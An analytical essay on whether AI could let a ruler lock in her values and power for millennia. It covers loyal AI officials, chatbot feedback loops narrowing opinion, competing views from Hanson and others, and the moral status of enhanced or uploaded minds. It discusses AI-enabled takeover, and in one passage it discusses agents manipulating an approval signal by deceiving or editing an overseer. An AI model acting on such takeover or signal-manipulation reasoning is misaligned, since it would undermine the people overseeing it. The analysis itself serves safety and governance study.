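A world government would remove both kinds of pressure, so Caplan thinks moving towards one is the great political danger. He thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the succession problem. An AI-enabled takeover of the whole world could bring both dangers at once. In a separate 2008 post for Econlib, he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, though he admitted this involved a lot of guesswork.

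The president might be able to close off later correction without conquering everyone. MacAskill discusses "defence-dominance", in which defending territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways around them. But if defence still had the advantage once people had invented every important technology, no power could ever take another's territory. He thinks this could happen in space. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, and whoever reached a system first might be able to hold it indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was strongest at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The president's officials might adopt either rule in her third year to prevent disputes over mining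 rights, and it could determine who held most of the galaxy's resources millions of years later.

Courts and elections can remove a government only if someone carries out the ruling or result. If a president cancels an election and a court orders her to hold it, someone has to open the polling stations, and someone has to arrest her if she refuses. If AI systems she controls do both jobs, she can ignore the order. She might still keep the courts, since they would be useful for settling property disputes.

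The remaining way to correct the president would be to persuade her. MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people feel pressure to defend their views against objections, and a dictator doesn't face this pressure. Silencing dissent used to take longer. Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, but their faith didn't disappear from Europe until about 1350. If every citizen asked an AI system for news, advice and help with school essays, the president could have the system leave an idea out of its answers, and most people might never come across that idea.

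New technology has sometimes helped dissenters, as the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect such upsets to end once society has invented all major technologies. They think these upsets could stop mattering even sooner if one coalition already dominates and has plenty of loyal AI, because no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overcome that lead.

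### Lock-in escape velocity

The president doesn't have to achieve all of this at once, since a regime can become more stable over time. Rulers reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" when each period of security lets them secure a longer one, such as ten years, then twenty, then forty. They could reach it long before they knew how to make their power permanent.

If the periods keep doubling, from 10 years to 20, 40, 80 and so on, 17 of them add up to 1,310,710 years. The table shows the regime's chance of lasting that long under two assumptions. In the first, it has a 10% risk of falling in every period, however long the period is. In the second, the risk starts at 10% and halves each period because the regime gets better at protecting itself.

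| Periods survived | Years since the start | Chance of survival, 10% risk in every period | Chance of survival, risk halves each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 48% | 81% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 17% | 81% |

A regime whose risk stayed at 10% per decade would have a 17% chance of lasting 170 years and about a 0.003% chance of lasting a thousand. The regime with doubling periods has the same 17% chance of lasting more than a million years.

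If the risk halves each period, almost nine-tenths of the total risk comes in the first seventy years. Most opportunities to correct the regime would then come within one human lifetime, while many people could still remember life before it.

The calculation assumes that the regime keeps getting safer, and some regimes wouldn't. Even the steady 10% is optimistic, because when a period is twice as long, the yearly risk from accidents and enemies has to fall by about half to keep the total the same. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give one reason to expect some improvement, which is that much of the effort needed for stability comes at the beginning. A government might have to reorganise itself to check its most important AI systems continuously. After that, making itself several times more stable might take little extra effort, although they also allow that other factors could increase the effort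 required.

Leaders would also have respectable reasons to start building the means to stay in power. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to bring new dangers, such as biological weapons that many people could make. Widespread surveillance could reduce some of these dangers, and it could also protect whoever was in power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if technological and political change sped up enough, rulers might need an unusually stable government just to survive to the end of a normal lifespan. A leader who wanted only to live that long in peace could therefore build much of what she would need to rule for a thousand years.

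She would also be making these decisions quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century that ran ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. At that speed, a parliament might approve an emergency surveillance law before anyone had asked how to repeal it.

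Good values might last in the same way. MacAskill suggests that the American founders' values could do so if the United States reaches superintelligence first and builds AI institutions on the liberal ideas in its constitution. In a summary of Forethought's essay *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he says he isn't very confident that events like these will occur. But he sees a more than one in three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly speeds up its own improvement, will begin within ten years.

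### Values that nobody meant to fix

So far the president has known what she wanted to preserve. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the world's values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if four conditions all hold: people have invented all major technologies, they no longer die of old age, engineers can easily give AI systems any goal, and no goal makes an AI much better at gaining power than any other.

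The values that last might come from the first AI systems to run the government. Suppose the president never thinks about farm animals. Her engineers train the first system on the writing of its time, most of which treats animals as property, and the system learns to do the same. It then drafts laws, marks children's essays and answers questions from millions of people. Ten years later, the engineers train its successor on those laws, essays and conversations. Each new system makes it a little harder for anyone to think otherwise, even though nobody decided that animals should be property forever.

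Researchers have started to study this kind of feedback in ordinary chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) begins with a mathematical model in which a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes rough measurements and also consults an AI system, which pools everybody's current estimates. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their overconfidence and passes it back to everyone.

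Whether the group finds the right number depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Suppose there are *n* people, the AI gives each person's opinion a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight of *b*, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If *n* × *a* × *b* is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right number. If it is more than 1, the group is certain to settle on a wrong one. With 100 people, weights of 0.05 give a product of 0.25, so the group succeeds, while weights of 0.2 give a product of 4, so it fails. When the product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements come in at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements almost entirely determine the group's answer.

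The proof doesn't establish how wrong the group will be, and even an error in the fifth decimal place would count. Qiu and colleagues also point out that a huge population wouldn't automatically cross the threshold, since people tend to trust each opinion less as a group gets larger. The model fits moral questions less well because nobody can measure the right answer, although the AI could still convince people that their shared opinion had independent support.

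Next, the researchers ran a simulation with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum. In every round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to all their opinions. In one run, they discussed whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average opinion started near 0.5 and ended near 0.9. On all four topics, the group moved close to one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the simulation introduced no new facts that might have changed their minds.

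The team also looked for the effect in about 838,000 real conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas related to morality, politics or religion were in the users' messages. The variety fell over time among GPT-4 users, as the hypothesis predicts, but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They found better support by looking at the dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. At all three switches they could test, the trend in variety turned downwards on their main measure, though other measures gave mixed results for one switch. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users pointed the same way on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. People may have started using the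 new versions for different tasks.

This is very different from a takeover. These people could have stopped using the chatbot or switched to a competitor. Less variety in what they typed also doesn't mean they had changed their minds, let alone irreversibly. The president's subjects might have only one AI system to ask, and she could keep it from learning anything that contradicted her.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, models a society in which each simulated person has an AI assistant that learns what the person values. As society changes, some values become more useful than others, and people gradually adopt them. But the assistant has learned from the person's past, so it pulls them back towards their old values. The paper calls the strength of this pull "alignment strength", though it really measures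 the assistant's influence.

If society changes at a constant speed, a person ends up following a fixed distance behind:

lag = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λ* × *w*)

Here *α* is the assistant's pull, *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and *w* is how quickly the person learns from society. With the standard settings of *α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, people are 40 time steps behind. The lag would be 20 steps with no pull and 120 with a pull of 0.5. If the assistant also updated five times as fast, the 120-step lag would fall back to 40.

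In simulations with sudden changes, people whose assistants had a strong pull took much longer to recover. After one extreme change, those with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 were still stuck when the simulation ended. They also kept using their assistants, because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it matches them and so don't notice when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

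The problem gets worse if institutions follow public opinion, because people who change slowly then slow the institutions too. The paper calls this "double stagnation". For example, if institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from society, and the other settings stay at their standard values, society changes at a third of the speed that outside events alone would produce, compared with half if the assistants exerted no pull.

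The model contains no data about real people, and its target is whatever values are most useful in a society. After the takeover, the most useful value might be obedience to the president. An assistant that kept pulling people back towards what they believed before she came to power would then help them resist her. The paper makes no ethical claim for its measure of usefulness, and it says that resisting a change in society can sometimes be a moral duty.

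In the version of the model closest to the president's case, the developer gives every assistant the same set of values. This makes different groups more alike even if they have little influence on one another. After a takeover, the president would choose those values. People in the model use their assistants less when they notice a mismatch with their own values, but the president could forbid her subjects to switch theirs off.

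## The case that no lock-in would last

The great empires of the past all fell or changed their values, and several writers expect the same of a regime run by AI. Some think the world's values would keep changing indefinitely, while others think the world would end up with whatever values competition favours, so it would hardly matter who had ruled first.

### Immortal rulers and competing descendants

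In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argued that AI makes value lock-in a real possibility, partly because software can survive indefinitely through exact copies. Robin Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that living forever doesn't give a ruler stable values or control of the world. Firms, clubs, cities and nations outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but its aims change too, and it "consistently rots". A world could also easily have many immortals who compete with one another. Of MacAskill's scenarios, Hanson thinks a permanent takeover could happen only in the one where a single AI improves itself so quickly that it overpowers everybody else. He calls this "foom" and doubts that it will happen.

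However, the case for lock-in rests on more than immortality. The regime that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe keeps resetting its officials and checking them against an unchanged original, which no firm or city has ever been able to do. Software rot is a closer comparison, but old programs mostly fail because the machines and other programs around them change. A regime that controlled all its own machines could slow those changes, but it would give up some progress.

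A takeover might not need foom either. Guive Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the share that China and the United States each have, to perhaps 95%. But Britain's output grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. That would still be a commanding lead, but the remaining countries might have nuclear weapons, which Assadi thinks could give even a coalition with 5% of world output significant leverage. Several countries might also speed up at nearly the same time.

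In *On Evolved Values*, another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson gives a broader reason to expect the president's values to disappear. Creatures that leave more descendants make up more of the future. Evolution has given humans a muddle of habits and desires that helped their ancestors reproduce. Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply want more descendants and know that they do, because a mind with that explicit aim can work out how to pursue it in unfamiliar surroundings. He expects this of artificial descendants as much as biological ones.

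A value could die out over time even if it only slightly handicapped the minds that held it. Suppose half the digital minds in the president's empire spend some of their resources honouring her constitution, and so make 1% fewer copies in each generation than the other half. After 1,000 generations, fewer than one mind in 20,000 would still honour it.

Laws would change which minds multiply, but some would still multiply faster than others. Hanson thinks that under an autocratic government, selection would favour the minds best at gaining its approval. Their loyalty might last only as long as it helped them have more descendants. He sees no way to avoid such selection except to stop evolution or nearly stop it, which would require a strong government over the whole civilisation. He thinks such a civilisation would risk slowly decaying while keeping its old values.

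But the president does have a strong government over the whole civilisation. Selection also needs inherited differences. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that diseases evolve because of occasional errors in copying DNA or RNA, and that digital error correction could make errors in copying AI systems extremely rare. AI systems would still come to differ through experience, but the regime could reset them and decide which ones to copy. Some values might also survive open competition, because a mind that loved the constitution could multiply as fast as its rivals and honour the constitution later. That wouldn't help values that require something every day, such as kindness to the minds doing the work.

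Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for a world with no single ruler, and he doesn't claim that lock-in is impossible. In his reply to MacAskill, he warns that central powers strong enough to hold back competition while people deliberate about values could lock in those values themselves. The president's regime is close to the kind of central power he warns about.

If no such power appears, the result might still be impossible to correct. In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farming societies tended to win when the two fought over territory. He thinks a world government, strong cooperation between powers or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent an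 evolutionary future. To illustrate, suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that cooperation then fails too, and a 50% chance that defenders then lack a strong advantage. The chance that all three are absent is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 18%.

Competition might become more decisive once invention slows down. Assadi argues that technology now changes so quickly that selection has little time to weed out customs that put a society at a disadvantage. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive practices could spread everywhere and last indefinitely, and neither the president nor anyone else would have the power to choose them.

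### Whether a regime can stay united

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues in the magazine's *God Hates Singletons* that a power with no rivals would break up from inside. He thinks minds and states are united only while they struggle against something outside themselves. A government has to divide its work among armies, spy agencies, industries and cities. Even if they share the same ultimate values, each needs resources and influence, and their plans conflict. Without a foreign enemy to make them cooperate, they compete for power and sometimes fight, and a war destroys any commitment that doesn't help somebody win it.

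Some of these divisions would begin as honest disagreements. Suppose the president's engineers can't decide whether to run the economy on giant factories or on tiny machines that copy themselves, so she gives each method a continent. Fifty years later, each continent has AI systems that understand only their own method and want the whole planet's energy to expand it. Both groups sincerely serve her constitution, but each believes the other will ruin it. If the president tries to settle every such dispute herself, Tivy expects her either to lose control as the system learns to evade her, or to absorb so much of the conflict that her mind stops being coherent.

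Tivy also makes a mathematical argument. Two AI systems might cooperate reliably if each could read the other's code and prove that the other would cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, spent years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their values and stay unified, but according to Tivy it gave up. One obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent mathematical system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove the general rule that everything it proves is true. An AI that trusted only proofs in such a system therefore couldn't fully verify a successor that reasoned the same way.

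*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a related problem. An agent smaller than its world can't start with a model of every way the world might be and rule out the wrong ones, as an ideal reasoner would. The paper warns that agents that fall short of this ideal tend to come into conflict with their future selves.

These results limit what a regime could prove about its officials, but a regime only needs officials who are reliable enough. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that many human governments are fairly stable even though their officials are far from sharing the government's goals. They suggest that a central source could settle disputes between loyal officials by interpreting the regime's values and making a judgement that everybody accepts. In the president's case, the stored judge would choose one economic method,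 and the losing continent would dismantle its machines.

The losing side might refuse because it sincerely believed the judge hadn't understood its method and was about to ruin the constitution. Tivy's evidence that it would refuse comes from people and human institutions, whose members also want things for themselves. AI officials might lack those wants, but nobody has seen how they would behave after fifty years of separate experience.

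Disunity wouldn't necessarily end value lock-in. Two factions of the president's regime could fight for a million years while both banned elections. Her values would disappear only if the fighting eroded them, as Tivy thinks it would. He also expects AGI, if it works, to cause human extinction, so his alternative to lock-in would be no better for her subjects.

### When the founders' concepts stop fitting the world

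A united regime could still lose track of what it was meant to do. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described how this can happen to a machine. The machine's goal refers to things in its picture of the world, which he calls its ontology. If it adopts a better picture without those things, the goal may no longer specify what to do. For example, engineers might program a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. The machine might then learn quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

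De Blanc tried to automatically translate an agent's goal from an old picture of the world into a new one. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers it has five. A program searches for a way to match the new positions to the old ones so that both pictures make similar predictions about what happens when the agent moves and what it will see. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the corresponding old end, and matched the middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about one half. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc presented the method as a first attempt, since it worked only for simple models and would take too much computing for large ones.

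Now suppose the president's constitution requires the state to protect "the nation", which at the time meant 50 million people with one body each. Two centuries later the country still has 50 million citizens, but one million of them have given up their bodies and exist as 1,000 digital copies each. A power shortage forces the regime to choose between running the copies and heating the cities where the other 49 million live.

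| Meaning of "the nation" | Share made up of copied minds |
|---|---|
| Every mind now running | 95% |
| Every citizen, however many copies they have | 2% |
| Every living human body | 0% |

The founders never had to choose between these meanings, because each citizen had one mind and one body. De Blanc's approach would look for the old event that most resembles switching off a copy. It is like a death in that somebody stops working and talking to their friends, but it is also a little like forgetting a week, since most of that person's memories survive in 999 other copies. In the corridor, the ambiguity fell in the middle, where the agent's goal didn't apply, but here it affects what the state has sworn to protect.

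A regime could try to avoid the problem by tying its goal to a signal, such as a button the president presses when she approves. The button would mean the same thing whatever her officials learned about physics or minds. De Blanc rejects this kind of solution because a signal only stands in for what its designers care about, and the agent might manipulate it. The president's officials could deceive her, or edit her mind so that she approved of everything.

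This difficulty would affect most values. *Embedded Agency* suggests that everything people value exists only in high-level descriptions of the world, not among atoms and quarks. A value's success can also lead to a crisis. Tivy thinks the American idea of liberty was clear in the eighteenth century and has grown ambiguous, and sometimes harmful, because of what it achieved. A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought a world power might also change its values by trying to make them consistent, as a person might if they believed that murder is wrong but killing for their country is right.

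The best reply is that a regime can survive an ontological crisis if its officials all accept the same answer, even a wrong one. The stored judge could rule that "the nation" means living bodies. The regime could also have banned uploading before anyone tried it. De Blanc notes that people go through such crises too. People who learn quantum physics, for example, still want a warm house.

But the founders' intentions might not survive a long series of rulings. If the judge had a 95% chance of settling each crisis as the president would have wanted, the chance of settling fifty in a row that way would be about 8%. Her constitution might come to mean something she would hate, while her subjects still had no say in its meaning.

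### Whether early effects wash out

A more general objection doesn't depend on how AI works. So much happens over long periods that the effects of any early event might "wash out". Suppose one of two value systems rules the world, with a 10% chance each century of a switch to the other. If the president's system rules now, it has about a 55% chance of ruling in a thousand years. After five thousand years its chance is almost exactly 50%, the same as if her rivals had won.

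In his Forethought essay, MacAskill replies that the causes of past upheaval may end. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot. Past rulers died, couldn't choose their successors' values, and faced inventions and invasions they hadn't foreseen. Technology could remove each of these limits. If the 10% chance of a switch halved every century, the president's system would still have about an 83% chance of ruling in the distant future. Early effects fade if upheaval continues at a steady rate, but they can last permanently if it declines quickly enough.

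Writers disagree about whether social change will die down. MacAskill's book compares society to molten glass that people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that history moves from early plasticity to later rigidity. Hanson has written more recently that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to make cultures adapt.

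People who make the wash-out objection often treat human extinction as an exception because it would be permanent. MacAskill thinks the contrast is less sharp than that. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. Anyone who thinks humans would make better use of this part of the universe than their replacements is already predicting how two civilisations' distant futures would compare.

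MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. This is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. A fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation by only about 18%, so even he expects most of the uncertainty to remain in 2100.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more radical objection in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can be justified in believing that anything they could do now will have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years ahead. One of his reasons is that people can't tell which actions are more likely to have good effects at that distance, and he applies this even to preventing nuclear war. His conclusion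 is about what people today can know, so the president's regime could last ten million years without contradicting it.

### What evidence would favour each side

Much of the dispute depends on whether one power becomes dominant, because Hanson's argument about selection works best if none does and Tivy's applies only after one has. A lasting regime would look more plausible if a single country's share of world output rose from 15% to well over half while AI was taking over research. If several countries sped up within a few years of each other, or small nuclear powers could still deter the leader, competition would probably continue to shape values. It would also help to know how AI systems behave when no common enemy unites them. Researchers could test this by giving copies of one system separate jobs and conflicting plans for a long time, then seeing whether the losers accepted a ruling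 against them. If the losers regularly refused, that would support Tivy's argument.

The sides also disagree about whether technology will stop producing upsets. If major discoveries became rarer even as AI researchers multiplied, that would suggest the supply was running out, as MacAskill's reply requires. A steady flow of inventions that overturned military balances or blurred old concepts would favour the sceptics. Researchers could test the blurring of concepts on a small scale by giving many copies of an AI system the same rule, teaching each copy different new facts, and asking them all to apply the rule. The more their rulings diverged with each new discovery, the harder lock-in would look.

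A regime that expected more upsets could try to prevent them by giving up progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would make its values easier to preserve, while Hanson thinks it would cause decay. In the Overcoming Bias comments, one reader argued that an immortal leader would choose stagnation anyway, since the leader could lose power through progress. Evidence for that reader's view would include governments giving up growth for control even when they could have had both. Hanson's view would gain support if organisations run by unchanging AI systems decayed within decades without being attacked.

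## Human as a kind of being: biology, shared experience and moral standing

If the president's regime lasts, she may change more than her constitution does. Suppose that at seventy she no longer ages and remembers everything she reads. At a hundred and sixty she has left her body and runs as a thousand emulated copies. At three hundred and sixty the copies have removed their fear, their grief and any need for other people. Whether she is still human at each age depends on what one thinks matters about being human. Philosophers have given several answers, though they wrote mostly about genetic engineering, and more often about parents and children than about rulers.

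### A nature that everyone shares

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Sorry, Our Souls Just Died* (2002), an extract from his book *Our Posthuman Future*, that human nature has given our species a stable continuity and helps define our most basic values. In the book, he calls the essential human quality "Factor X" and thinks it entitles every member of the species to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. According to a review in The Christian Century, Factor X consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions.

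Fukuyama also thinks human nature limits which political regimes are possible, so a technology that could reshape people might harm liberal democracy. Caplan's account of Soviet disillusionment fits this idea, since party members wanted what most people want and the party couldn't change that. The president could change what people want, at least for the ten billion digital citizens she designed.

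Fukuyama worries more about changes that combine a clear benefit with a subtle harm than about obvious dangers. Nuclear weapons frightened people from the start, so governments regulated them strictly. A drug that ended depression might also take away creativity, and that loss would be much harder to notice. The president's edits raise the same worry because not panicking in crowds looks like a plain improvement. In a talk about the book, Fukuyama (2002) said he wanted to steer technology towards therapy and away from "human redesign". By that standard, stopping her ageing might count as medicine, but giving her perfect memory probably wouldn't.

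In *Our Posthuman Future*, Francis Fukuyama also describes the view he opposes. According to that view, evolution made humans what they are and may go on changing them, and people may have no fixed characteristics beyond a general ability to choose what they want to be. If so, it is hard to see why dignity should require them to keep emotions that evolution produced by accident.

Another difficulty for Factor X is that its traits don't always accompany a human body. An emulation of the president could have reason, moral choice, language and emotions without a biological body. A patient with severe brain damage belongs to the species but may have lost all four. Fukuyama wants to protect every member of the species, so he has to include the patient, whose dignity must then come from species membership rather than from those traits. On that reading, the president loses her special standing when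 she leaves her body, even if her mind hasn't changed.

*Toward a More Communitarian Future?*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, finds Fukuyama more persuasive about the dangers than about how a liberal democracy should govern them. Any limit on self-modification would face a further problem under the president, who would both enforce it and want to exceed it.

### People whom someone else designed

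In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) was more concerned with relations between people. Every child depends on its parents, but they raise it partly through words and reasons, so an adolescent can criticise that upbringing and break away from it. If the parents also selected her genes to suit their own plans, she can't free herself from that choice in the same way. Habermas fears that she may stop seeing herself as the undivided author of her own life. She also can't be her designer's equal, because the two can never exchange places, and Habermas writes that "no dependence on another person must be irreversible."

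This argument has little bearing on the president's edits to herself. In a reply to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Habermas listed four conditions that his argument assumed: someone else makes the change, the affected person knows about it, she remains the same person, and she refuses to accept it as part of herself. He agreed that the argument "becomes irrelevant" when people choose the change for themselves, which he compared to cosmetic surgery. He still doubts that a brilliant memory is always a benefit, since being unable to forget can be a curse.

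The argument applies much better to the minds she makes. Habermas compares the programmed child to a clone, whose future is less open because it is modelled on a life somebody else has already lived. An exact copy of the president would remember choosing to be copied, so it might accept the arrangement. But a copy she edited before switching it on, so that it would enjoy auditing tax returns forever, would be in the same position as the programmed child, and so would her digital citizens.

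Habermas admits that societies of naturally born people are full of violence, despotism and exploitation, but he thinks these can scandalise us only because we know things could be different. Stalin was a cobbler's son, and in principle any of his subjects could have changed places with him. A citizen whose loyalty the president specified in advance could not change places with her, so her power over that citizen is harder to correct than Stalin's was over his subjects.

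The citizens would probably not complain. If they sincerely love the constitution, none of them rejects what the president gave them, so one of the four conditions fails. Habermas discusses a similar case, in which a designer determines someone's entire biological identity, and says that other people may object on behalf of a person who can't. In the president's country, the 50 million humans she didn't design could make that objection.

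Critics have attacked the argument in its original setting. Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy doubted that a person's standing should depend on whether chance or a designer fixed her genes. A reviewer of *The Future of Human Nature* in Metapsychology objected that the genome isn't a program, because it shapes an organism only together with many other factors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), recalled that people in the 1970s wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived through in vitro fertilisation. He thinks a designed child would have as much choice in life as any other, and perhaps more if she were healthier and cleverer. *What is the Habermasian Perspective on New Genetic Technologies?* (2024) reviews twenty years of such criticism and still finds the argument from autonomy promising.

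Most of these objections are weaker in the president's case. An engineer who writes a digital citizen's preferences comes much closer to programming than a parent who picks genes does, and the president wants to narrow what her citizens might choose. Hans Jonas feared that the living would hold future generations in bondage. Bostrom also replies to him, arguing that descendants with better technology could undo what their ancestors had done. They could do so only if they controlled the technology, and here the president controls it.

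### Experiences that an enhanced mind might lose

In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued against "radical" enhancement, which means raising abilities "to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings" (definition quoted in *Truly Human Enhancement*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). He accepts some moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to the present human range. Bronstein (*Book review*, 2010) notes that he had earlier defended parents' use of reproductive technology to enhance their children, provided it enriched the children's life plans.

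His argument relies on a distinction between external and internal goods, which John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains with an example from Alasdair MacIntyre. The prize money a successful chess player can win is an external good because it is only a result of playing well. Planning an attack and thinking carefully through an endgame are internal goods because they exist only in playing the game. A player who saw the best move instantly might win every prize but lose the internal good of thinking through an endgame.

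Agar believes that much of what people care about might seem worthless to someone with a far more powerful mind. In his reply to Danaher, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he gives the examples of love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen, whose novels matter to us because of what they tell us about human beings. According to Danaher's account of Agar in IEET's *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, we also can't accurately imagine what such a mind would enjoy instead, so Agar thinks we are right to be uninterested in it.

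Agar sees nothing "objectively inferior" about being posthuman, or about being a chimpanzee, but thinks that someone with his values would be unwise to become either. According to *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, he is concerned with what makes continued existence "meaningful or valuable" to a person, which is separate from whether she remains the same individual. His argument therefore gives the president a reason to stop at sixty, while she still loves her husband and her novels, but it gives the mind at three hundred and sixty no reason to go back, because that mind no longer values what it lost.

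Danaher suggested that people might avoid the loss by changing gradually, with each stage strongly linked to the one before. Agar answered that dementia is bad even when it comes on slowly. Slow change can indeed be terrible, but dementia takes abilities away, while many of the president's edits add them. She loses her attachment to certain people and things, and Agar and his critics disagree about whether that loss outweighs the gains.

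A longer life needn't cause the same loss. The publisher's summary of *Humanity's End* warns that radical life extension could remove experiences of great value, but Agar says in the letter that his argument about human identity gives no grounds for rejecting life extension. The book also warns that the most dramatic ways of increasing our cognitive powers could kill us. Uploading might do that if emulations turned out not to be conscious. The president would then die at the moment of transfer, and nobody would notice that the thousand machines governing in her name weren't conscious.

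Agar (2025) partly retracted his position in *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement*. He now thinks radical enhancement may be imprudent and immoral for people who stay on Earth but essential for those who settle in space. The president could exploit this argument, since her regime would eventually have to leave Earth to outlast the sun. But Agar still expects people to sort the enhancements they need from those they should reject. A settler might need an enhancement that protects her from radiation, but it is much less clear why she would need one that stops her from grieving.

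### Persons who aren't human

Bostrom defends transhumanism, the view that people should be free to improve their bodies and minds through technology. He says "dignity" can mean either moral status, in particular the right to basic respect, or worthiness, a quality that admirable people have and vicious people lack. He argues that posthumans could have dignity in both senses.

He thinks Fukuyama treats moral status as a fixed quantity, so that giving it to new kinds of being would take it from infants or disabled people. But Western societies have extended full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and he sees no reason why including posthumans should exclude anyone else. He adds that modern people, who telephone each other and live three times as long, might already look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer.

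In *Beyond Humanity?*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan also gives personhood the central place. In his view personhood is a threshold, and every being with the characteristics of a person has the same moral status, whether or not it has human DNA. If the president's emulations are conscious, can reason and can respond to reasons, each of the thousand is a person, and deleting one to save electricity would be very different from deleting a file.

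None of these writers discusses a ruler like the president, so the table applies their criteria to her.

| View | No ageing, perfect memory | A thousand emulated copies | No fear, grief or need of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukuyama | Human, though the memory goes beyond therapy | Doubtful, since they have human faculties but no human body | Has lost much of the emotional part of Factor X |
| Habermas | No objection to changes she chose | Copies she edited in advance aren't sole authors of their lives | Close to a life without moral feeling, which he thinks not worth living |
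| Agar | Longer life acceptable, memory possibly too radical | Possibly dead, and perhaps cut off from human relationships | Cut off from the goods of love and friendship, but not inferior |
| Bostrom and Buchanan | A person with full moral status | Each copy a person, if conscious and able to reason | Still a person if she can reason, but perhaps not an admirable one |

### Moral status and fitness to rule

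The bottom row of the table shows that a being can keep full moral status while losing qualities people might want in a ruler. Moral status concerns how others may treat her, not what power they can safely give her. A newborn baby, for example, has full moral status but is not fit to run a country. If rebels captured the president's copies at three hundred and sixty, torturing them for revenge would be wrong, but the rebels would not owe them a share in government.

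The opposition would have a practical reason to keep these separate. If it campaigned on the slogan that the president was no longer human, it would also threaten thousands of harmless people who might also have uploaded their minds by then, perhaps to escape a fatal illness. It could avoid this by arguing that she had become unfit to rule humans, without denying that she is a person.

Bostrom also asks for more than personhood when somebody might gain this much power. He says that anyone who wants to create, or become, a being capable of taking over the planet would have to make sure that the being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He considered this a remote case, far from the gradual improvements he was defending, but the president's case is much closer to it.

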